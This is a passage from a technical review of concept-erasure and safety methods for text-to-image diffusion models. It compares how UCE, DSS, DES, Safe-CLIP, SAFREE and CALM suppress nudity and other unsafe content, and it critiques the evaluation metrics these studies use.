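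They tested the method on ten kinds of object and five artists' styles. The table gives averages. "Target" is the share of images in which a classifier still recognised the erased concept, and "loss" is the drop, in percentage points, in recognition of the other concepts.

| Test | Target: UCE | Target: double projection | Loss: UCE | Loss: double projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 7.8% | 0.8% | 6.7 | 2.4 |
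| Objects, FLUX | 23.9% | 1.0% | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Artists, Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 14.5% | 11.7% | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Two objects account for most of UCE's apparent weakness at erasing objects from Stable Diffusion. After erasure, the classifier still recognised golf balls in 56% of images and cassette players in 12%. UCE's released code represents a phrase by its last token, so it edits "ball" but not "golf". Without these two objects, the average recognition rates are 1.3% for UCE and 0.8% for double projection. Double projection's advantage in preservation is more robust. On the remaining eight objects, UCE loses 5.0 points and double projection loses 1.9. For FLUX, the paper's text gives UCE's loss as 23.9%, but in the results table that figure is the target's recognition rate.

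Double projection still causes some loss on Stable Diffusion, even though its formula leaves listed embeddings unchanged. Zhang and colleagues explain that the formula protects a concept's embedding on its own, but a word's vector in a real prompt also depends on its position and the words around it. On FLUX they edited the encoder's first layer, where neither has affected the vector yet. The loss was smaller there, which fits this explanation, although FLUX is also a different generator. An edit at that layer can't use context, so it would treat "nude" the same way in "nude lipstick" and "a nude woman".

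The edit does not protect meanings that are missing from the preserve list. An unlisted embedding y moves by (t⊥ · y) / |t⊥|² times the target's change. If the target has length 1 and the preserve list spans 80% of its squared length, |t⊥|² is 0.2, and an unlisted embedding of length 1 that points along t⊥ moves 2.2 times as far as the target. A longer list protects more meanings but shortens t⊥, which can increase the damage to meanings that are still unlisted.

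This matters more for nudity than for cassette players, because an operator might put bathing, surgery and swimwear on the preserve list but forget breastfeeding and life drawing. None of the tests covers nudity. The main results measure the other objects in the same set of ten, which the edit was designed to preserve. Another test, on seven objects including coffee mugs and airliners, found a loss of only 0.4 points after erasing "cassette player" from FLUX, but it is unclear from the description which of the seven were on the preserve list.

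### Finding a nearby harmless anchor automatically

Both UCE and double projection need someone to choose the harmless concepts. Gong (2026), in *Dynamic Eraser for Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tries to automate the choice. Simply moving away from an unsafe concept can lead to a sparse part of the embedding space, where the generator produces incomplete or unclear images. His method, Dynamic Semantic Steering (DSS), therefore looks for real harmless prompts near the edge of the unsafe region:

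1. It encodes a set of unsafe prompts and uses principal component analysis to reduce the number of dimensions, keeping at least 95% of the variation.
2. It estimates how densely the prompts are packed around each one and takes the densest as the centre.
3. It moves from the centre in the direction in which the density falls fastest, until the density changes by less than 5%.
4. It finds the most similar embeddings in a large pool of harmless prompts, such as COCO captions. These are the anchors.

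The choice of direction in step 3 is weak. Near a peak, the density falls in every direction, so the steepest one may depend on which prompts happened to be sampled. The density estimate also uses only unsafe prompts, so it contains no information about where the harmless ones are until step 4 brings them in. Searching the pool directly for the captions closest to the centre would be a useful comparison.

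DSS then decides whether to edit, using features from one of the denoiser's cross-attention layers. It scores the current prompt by comparing its features with S, the average for unsafe prompts, and H, an average of the anchors weighted toward those that resemble the prompt. The threshold lies halfway between the highest score of any harmless calibration prompt and the lowest score of any unsafe one, so two unusual prompts can determine it.

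If a prompt exceeds the threshold, DSS moves its features f along the line from S to H. It chooses the length of the move, a, by minimising

|f + a(H − S) − H|² + λ|a(H − S)|²

The first term draws the features toward the anchor and the second limits the change. Setting the derivative to zero gives

a = (f − H) · (S − H) / [(1 + λ)|S − H|²]

When λ is 0, the edit sets the features' component along this line equal to the anchor's and leaves everything at right angles to the line unchanged. This is the edit of Marshall and colleagues, with H as the reference vector. Because H depends on the prompt, DSS can use different reference levels for a bathing prompt and a soup prompt, which a single average baseline can't do. When λ is 1, the edit moves the features only half as far.

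In Gong's tests on Stable Diffusion v1.4, automatic anchors did about as well as anchors chosen by hand. The share of images with sexual content fell from 69.4% to 0.0% with automatic anchors and 0.6% with manual ones, and the share with violence fell from 85.0% to 35.5% and 30.5%, respectively. Correcting only the text embeddings left sexual content in 9.4% of images, so the full result also depends on changes inside the denoiser.

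Image quality on COCO captions was almost the same with DSS (CLIP score 27.09) as without it (27.03). But these captions are far from nudity and would rarely trigger an edit, and they may come from the same collection as the anchors. The test is therefore weak evidence of how DSS affects medical or bathing prompts.

### Retraining the encoder

A fixed vector or matrix applies the same rule to every prompt, whereas a retrained encoder can respond differently to different combinations of words. Safe-CLIP (2023) retrains CLIP on matched safe and unsafe examples. It trains the encoder to give an unsafe caption the embedding that the original CLIP gave its safe counterpart, and to keep the embeddings of safe captions unchanged. In the simple model, this means learning to map h + sv to h, and h to itself. The encoder does not need an explicit v, but it has to generalise from the pairs to prompts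 it hasn't seen.

Ahn and Jung, in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, keep this overall plan but choose a very different target. Their method, Distorting Embedding Space (DES), also starts from pairs of unsafe and safe prompts, 6,911 of them about sexual content. For each unsafe prompt, DES picks the safe prompt whose embedding has the lowest cosine similarity to the unsafe one, rather than the safe prompt it was paired with. The target is that safe prompt's embedding minus a fixed multiple of the "nudity" embedding.

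Ahn and Jung assume that a more distant target makes the encoder harder to attack, but editing toward one discards the rest of the prompt. For example, one adversarial prompt produced a painting of a fox. A picture of the same scene with clothed people would have kept more of the request, and Safe-CLIP's training is meant to produce that kind of result.

They also found that even the safe prompts selected as least like the unsafe ones had a positive cosine with "nudity". A common component would produce this when the direction is the embedding of a bare word. If so, subtracting "nudity" from the target would also remove part of that common component. They warn that subtracting too much moves the target outside the space the generator learned to use.

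DES trains the encoder with three losses. One draws unsafe prompts toward their targets, and another draws the word "nudity" toward the empty prompt, so that attackers can't extract a usable nudity vector. The third protects safe prompts. If h is a safe prompt's original embedding, h̃ its embedding from the retrained encoder and n the "nudity" embedding scaled to length 1, the third loss is

[1 − cos(h̃, h)] + [1 − cos(h̃ + αn, h)]

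where α is a constant. The first bracket is zero when the new embedding has the same direction as the old one. The second adds nudity to the new embedding before comparing it with the original, which gives a smaller loss to safe prompts that already resemble nudity. Ahn and Jung intend this to constrain such prompts less, so the prompts with the highest baseline overlap deliberately get the least protection.

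The second bracket also reaches zero when h̃ is a positive multiple of h − αn, so it pulls safe embeddings away from nudity while the first bracket holds them in place. For a prompt about life drawing, the two brackets conflict, and the outcome depends on training.

In images that Stable Diffusion v1.5 generated from I2P prompts, a detector found 851 exposed body parts without DES and 16 with it. DES also reduced the average success rate of four sets of adversarial prompts from 78.0% to 0.5%. The same prompts succeeded 37.3% of the time against Safe-CLIP. This fits the assumption that distant targets are more robust, although the two methods also differ in their data and losses. On COCO captions, the CLIP score fell from 26.46 with the original encoder to 25.52 with DES.

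Widening the concept did more damage to images from harmless prompts. Ahn and Jung added 8,931 pairs about violence and illegal activity and replaced "nudity" with "nudity, blood, politics" in the loss that neutralises the word. Across six other categories of I2P prompts, the share of unsafe images fell from 30.1% to 1.9%. But the CLIP score on harmless captions dropped further, to 24.90, and FID rose from 15.4 to 19.1. "Politics" has many harmless uses, and training the encoder to treat the list as an empty prompt could damage them. A test on prompts about elections, surgery and classical nudes would measure that damage more directly than a test on everyday captions.

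## How far the text direction controls the picture

Safeguards such as CALM and Safe-CLIP change a prompt's embedding, but the picture also depends on the generator's weights and the random noise it starts from. Changing the embedding may therefore barely change the picture, and an embedding with no component along v can still lead to an unsafe picture.

### How the generator weights each direction

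A generator responds more strongly to some directions in its text embeddings than to others. Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, studied this in Stable Diffusion v2.1, whose cross-attention layers contain 195 heads. Each head multiplies the token embeddings by a fixed matrix and adds the result, weighted by attention, to the developing image. They split each matrix into components:

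W = Σ σᵢaᵢbᵢᵀ

Here aᵢ is a direction in the embedding space, bᵢ is a direction in the head's output, and σᵢ is the gain from one to the other. If a filter removes (e · v)v from a token embedding e, that token's contribution through the head changes by a vector of length

|e · v| √(Σ σᵢ²(v · aᵢ)²)

A filter measures only the size of a component in the text embedding, but the component's effect on the output also depends on the generator's gain along that direction. Suppose a head has a gain of 5 along a₁ and 0.1 along a₂. Removing a component of 0.5 along a₂ changes the output by 0.05, while removing a component of 0.1 along a₁ changes it by 0.5, so the smaller edit has ten times the effect. This calculation leaves out the edit's effect on the attention weights.

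Bae and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style", to find the components that matter for a concept. They took the difference between the two prompts' average token embeddings, multiplied its part along each aᵢ by the gain σᵢ, ranked the results, and set the gains of the top components to zero. In their example images, removing the top 15–20% eliminated nudity and left clothed figures or empty scenes. Removing more than 30% could lower the overall quality.

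Images generated using only the top components showed a pattern without a scene for artistic styles, but whole human figures with their surroundings for nudity. Nudity therefore seems to share components with people inside the generator as well as in the text encoder. The empty scenes fit this explanation, because the edit removed the person along with the nudity.

### The same text can give safe and unsafe pictures

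*No Safe Dose* compares versions of the same generator trained on collections with different shares of unsafe images. The text encoder, T5-Gemma, stayed fixed, so each prompt had the same embeddings in every version, and the embeddings can't explain differences between versions. Each version was tested on 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 meant to elicit unsafe images, in nine categories from nudity to disasters. When the training collection had no flagged images, 16.6% of the generated images were unsafe, compared with 26.4% when 9.6% of the training images were unsafe.

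The researchers then trained the cleanest version further on about 3,000 attractive images that four classifiers had all labeled safe. The share of unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, again with no change to the encoder. The researchers suggest that the extra training made the pictures more realistic, which makes unsafe content easier to draw and to detect.

The starting noise also affects whether an image is unsafe. The researchers generated 16 images from each of 256 test prompts, using the model version trained without flagged images. Of these prompts, 57% never produced an unsafe image, 2% always did, and 40% produced both safe and unsafe images from the same embedding, depending on the starting noise.

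A prompt's toxicity can also be a poor predictor of whether its image is unsafe. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) had three experts label each of 8,015 images from Stable Diffusion v1.4, and scored the prompts with Perspective API, which rates how toxic a text is. Every prompt from the forum 4chan scored as highly toxic, but only 23.1% of their images were unsafe. Of the I2P prompts, 1.5% scored as highly toxic, but 41.0% of their images were unsafe.

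Many 4chan posts express opinions and give an image generator little to draw. Toxicity also differs from overlap with an unsafe direction, because an insult can be toxic without describing an unsafe image. The result is therefore evidence mainly against filters that detect offensive wording.

### Removing one average direction

In the test mentioned earlier, *No Safe Dose* removed the difference between the mean embeddings of unsafe and safe prompts. The test used the same 256 prompts, again with 16 images each, and the generator trained without flagged images.

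| Direction removed | Unsafe images | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 14.5–16.7% |
| Unsafe direction | 16.8% | 15.7–18.0% |
| Random direction | 15.4% | 14.3–16.5% |

Removing the unsafe direction didn't reduce the share of unsafe images. If the images count as independent samples, the data rule out a reduction of more than about 0.4 percentage points. This supports the conclusion that this direction doesn't carry the remaining unsafe content, but not the researchers' broader conclusion that no single linear feature of the encoder does.

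The direction averages nine categories, so deleting it can leave most of each category's own component in place. The prompts also weren't matched pairs, so the difference between the means may partly reflect differences in subject and style. Measuring how well the direction separates new unsafe prompts from safe ones would show whether it captured the concept.

The choice of generator may also matter. This one was trained on almost no unsafe images, so it may produce them by combining harmless elements, such as a person, a knife and red paint. Repeating the test on the version trained with 9.6% unsafe images would show whether the text direction matters more when a generator has learned from such images.

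Other directions do affect the picture. In the earlier experiment by Poppi and colleagues, adding a direction from matched pairs greatly reduced the share of flagged images from Flux1-Schnell. They added a vector instead of projecting one out, so the embedding could move past zero to the harmless side. The two experiments also used different generators and encoders, so we can't tell which difference was decisive.

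### Replacing the whole encoder

Replacing the encoder had a much larger effect than removing one direction. When the researchers trained the generator with Safe-CLIP instead of T5-Gemma, the share of unsafe images fell from 16.6% to 9.6%. With the original CLIP, the share was 14.7%, so about 2 points of the 7-point drop came from switching to CLIP and about 5 from Safe-CLIP's safety training.

Some of the difference could be chance, because retraining the same generator can give a different result. With T5-Gemma and no flagged training images, 25 measurements over five training runs ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%. (The published table has the same numbers in its first row and first column, so some entries may be wrong.) The gap between T5-Gemma and the original CLIP is well within this spread, but the Safe-CLIP result is below all 25 measurements. Safe-CLIP also did better than CLIP according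 to all four image classifiers, and it did better when the training collection contained some unsafe images.

These results show that the encoder matters, but not that a single direction in its embedding space explains the improvement. Safe-CLIP's retraining can change the embeddings of different prompts in different ways. The researchers also trained a new generator for each encoder, so the one paired with Safe-CLIP had learned to work with its embeddings from the start.

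Park and colleagues tested Safe-CLIP with Stable Diffusion v1.4. It reduced the share of Ring-A-Bell prompts that produced nudity from 79.7% to 58.2%. For sexual prompts from ViSU, whose training set was used to train Safe-CLIP, the share fell from 42.9% to 14.3%. Its success may therefore depend partly on how closely the test prompts resemble its training examples.

Even with a safer encoder, later changes to the generator can also make the output less safe. In *No Safe Dose*, further training on safe images raised the unsafe share from 9.2% to 18.6% with Safe-CLIP and from 15.8% to 24.5% with T5-Gemma, on a smaller sample of prompts. Safe-CLIP kept most of its advantage, but the Safe-CLIP version was less safe after the extra training than the T5-Gemma version had been before it.

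### SAFREE and CALM in generated images

Park and colleagues compared SAFREE, which projects selected tokens away from an unsafe subspace, with CALM, which moves tokens toward harmless counterparts and also corrects the denoiser. The first three rows give the share of harmful prompts for which the classifier NudeNet found nudity in images from Stable Diffusion v1.4. The last two rows use COCO captions.

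| Test | Unmodified | SAFREE | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 79.7% | 27.8% | 7.6% |
| UnlearnDiff-Atk | 80.2% | 28.4% | 17.6% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 96.2% | 60.3% | 18.2% |
| FID (lower is better) | 24.5 | 26.4 | 24.7 |
| CLIP score (higher is better) | 0.312 | 0.308 | 0.309 |

Both safeguards work to some extent, so changing the text embedding can change the picture. But CALM's advantage doesn't come entirely from the text. To separate the sources of that advantage, Park and colleagues ran three trials with 30 harmful prompts each. They also tested removing one shared unsafe subspace from every prompt.

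| Method | Prompts that produced nudity | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| One shared subspace removed | 45.6% | 0.313 |
| CALM with only the denoiser correction | 28.9% | 0.299 |
| CALM with only the text correction | 10.0% | 0.274 |
| Full CALM | 6.7% | 0.268 |

The text correction did more to prevent nudity than the denoiser correction. Adding the denoiser correction to the text correction prevented nudity in only about one more prompt out of 30, which could easily be chance. The CLIP score fell along with the nudity, but some of that drop may be intended if the score measures how well a censored picture matches a prompt that asked for nudity.

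Removing one shared subspace left unsafe content in the pictures and had the highest CLIP score of the four methods. This agrees with Park and colleagues' argument that a shared subspace doesn't cover enough unsafe meanings. The test doesn't show whether removing one damages harmless pictures, because all the prompts were harmful.

The choice of words in CALM's list seems to affect pictures less than the subspace instability described earlier might suggest. Park and colleagues replaced the original list with lists written by two other language models. With these lists, 12.2% and 21.3% of MMA-Diffusion prompts produced nudity, compared with 18.2% for the original. In a separate test on 30 prompts, keeping only a quarter of the pairs changed the rate only slightly, from 10.0% to 8.9%.

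The results varied much more between generators. The next table uses Ring-A-Bell, which pairs each harmful prompt with a normal one. Park and colleagues used the normal prompts to measure how closely the images matched the text.

| Generator | Nudity: unmodified | Nudity: SAFREE | Nudity: CALM | Text match: unmodified | Text match: SAFREE | Text match: CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 69.6% | 30.4% | 24.1% | 0.282 | 0.273 | 0.275 |
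| FLUX.1 | 73.4% | 72.2% | 43.0% | 0.311 | 0.261 | 0.286 |
| SANA1.5 | 39.2% | 27.8% | 16.5% | 0.324 | 0.278 | 0.296 |
| OmniGen2 | 62.0% | 32.9% | 19.0% | 0.268 | 0.194 | 0.264 |

On FLUX.1, SAFREE had almost no effect on nudity. The published rates, 73.4% and 72.2%, fit a test with 79 prompts, and if so they differ by a single prompt. But the score for how well the pictures matched their prompts fell from 0.311 to 0.261, so SAFREE did change the pictures. It seems to have removed requested content while leaving the nudity in place.

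SAFREE may have failed on FLUX.1 because the generator receives a pooled CLIP embedding as well as token embeddings from T5. If this version of SAFREE edited only the T5 embeddings, the pooled embedding would still encode the original prompt. The subspace could also be a poor fit for T5, or the generator could respond weakly to the directions that SAFREE removes. SAFREE did better on FLUX.2-klein in the *InGuard* tests described earlier, so the failure doesn't extend to every related generator.

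These tests mostly concern nudity. For other harms, Park and colleagues generated 200 images from prompts in ViSU's 20 categories and used a vision-language model to check them for unsafe content. It detected such content in 32.0% of the unmodified images, 20.5% with SAFREE, 11.5% with CALM and 9.0% with Safe-CLIP. Ten images per category are too few to show which categories each method handles well.

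### What FID and CLIP score can miss

The COCO results make both safeguards look nearly harmless. To calculate FID, researchers pass two collections of images through a neural network and compare the resulting features. If the features have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂, then

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In these tests, one collection contains generated images and the other contains real photographs. The formula never compares an image with its prompt, so exchanging the pictures of a dog and a kitchen between their captions would leave FID unchanged.

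FID also dilutes damage to rare subjects. Suppose 1% of the prompts are safety-adjacent, and a safeguard shifts the features of their images by a distance d. The overall mean moves by only 0.01d, and if the two means were equal beforehand, the first term of the formula rises by 0.0001d².

In practice the means aren't equal, and a safeguard can even improve FID by making the pictures look more like typical photographs. This may have happened with STG, another safeguard Park and colleagues tested, which adjusts the text embedding during generation. Its FID was 21.7, better than the unmodified generator's 24.5, but its CLIP score was lower.

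The CLIP score compares each image with its prompt, but the reported figure is an average. If a safeguard lowered the score by 0.10 for 100 safety-adjacent captions and left 9,900 others unchanged, the average would fall by only 0.001. CALM lowered the average on COCO by 0.003, which could reflect a slight effect on many everyday scenes or severe damage to a few unusual ones.

*No Safe Dose* has the same limitation. On COCO captions, the generator trained with CLIP had an FID of 29.2 and a CLIP score of 0.258, and the one trained with Safe-CLIP had 29.0 and 0.252. The researchers conclude that Safe-CLIP's safety training didn't affect quality. These scores are reasonable evidence for that in everyday scenes, but little evidence for it in images of surgery or classical nudes.

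Park and colleagues measured damage to safety-adjacent meanings in embeddings. For images, they show examples in which CALM keeps more of an allowed scene than other safeguards, but examples can't establish how often this happens. A stronger test would be to generate pictures from many safety-adjacent prompts with and without the safeguard, using the same starting noise, and have people judge whether the requested subject remained.

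### Harmless content in unsafe prompts

Some benchmarks check whether the harmless parts of an unsafe prompt still appear in the picture. An early example, *Six-CD* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024), tested ten methods that change a generator's weights or its denoising steps. If a method removes Mickey Mouse from "Mickey Mouse is eating a burger", the picture should still show someone or something eating a burger.

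The in-prompt CLIP score measures how closely an image generated from an unsafe prompt matches a version of that prompt written without the unwanted concept. To check this measure, 15 people compared 50 pairs of images, and their choices agreed with the score 87% of the time.

The in-prompt score was lower than the score for entirely harmless prompts for every method and category. Because the two scores came from different prompts, Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison using images generated from harmless versions of the same prompts. The in-prompt score was still lower in almost all cases. They conclude that removal damages the harmless part of an unsafe prompt more than it damages an entirely harmless prompt.

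Some of this gap may have nothing to do with removal. Even with no safeguard active, a picture of a nude person eating a burger may match "eating a burger" less well than a picture made from that phrase alone. In a test on another generator, DPO-Diffusion, the removal method EMCID left nudity in 89% of images, yet it scored 0.293 on unsafe prompts and 0.332 on harmless ones. SDD, which left nudity in only 8%, scored 0.263 and 0.319. The gap was 0.056 with SDD and 0.039 with EMCID, so most of it appeared even with a method that removed little. Subtracting the unmodified generator's gap on the same prompts would give a better estimate of the damage from removal.

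Ren and colleagues also tested side effects on related concepts by removing celebrities and then prompting for 44 others. After they removed one celebrity, most methods left the model able to draw the others. After they removed ten, the model drew the others much worse with UCE and with ESD, a method that retrains the generator. After they removed 50, only three methods preserved the others well, and those three were poor at removing the targets. *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, the 2026 study that found damaged images of donkeys and zebras after erasing "horse", suggests that such side effects persist.

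Chen and colleagues looked for side effects within pictures of nude people. They measured the percentage by which each of 13 methods reduced the number of exposed breasts, buttocks and genitals, and the percentage by which it reduced the number of exposed feet, armpits and bellies. They then subtracted the second percentage from the first. A larger difference means the method's effect was more specific to sexual body parts.

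The table shows results for three strengths of Safe Latent Diffusion, the safeguard that steers noise predictions away from unsafe keywords. The second column covers four sets of unsafe prompts, and the last two columns use COCO captions.

| Strength | Reduction in unsafe images | Difference between body parts | FID | CLIP score × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 58.4% | 12.0 points | 24.0 | 25.5 |
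| Strong | 80.2% | 6.0 points | 27.7 | 24.7 |
| Maximum | 91.8% | 3.8 points | 33.4 | 23.8 |

As the strength increased, the safeguard removed more unsafe content, but it also became less focused and damaged everyday pictures more. SalUn was the least focused of the 13 methods. Its difference was −6.4 points, meaning it removed feet, armpits and bellies more often than sexual body parts. Chen and colleagues suggest that SalUn learned to associate the whole body with nudity because it was trained on unsafe images.

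The difference between body parts is hard to interpret on its own. A method that removes nothing scores zero, and so does one that removes every exposed body part. Dressing a nude person also covers the belly, so a good edit could get a low score. The images came from prompts for unsafe content, so the score doesn't measure whether a method would also change the bare feet and arms in a requested picture of a swimmer.
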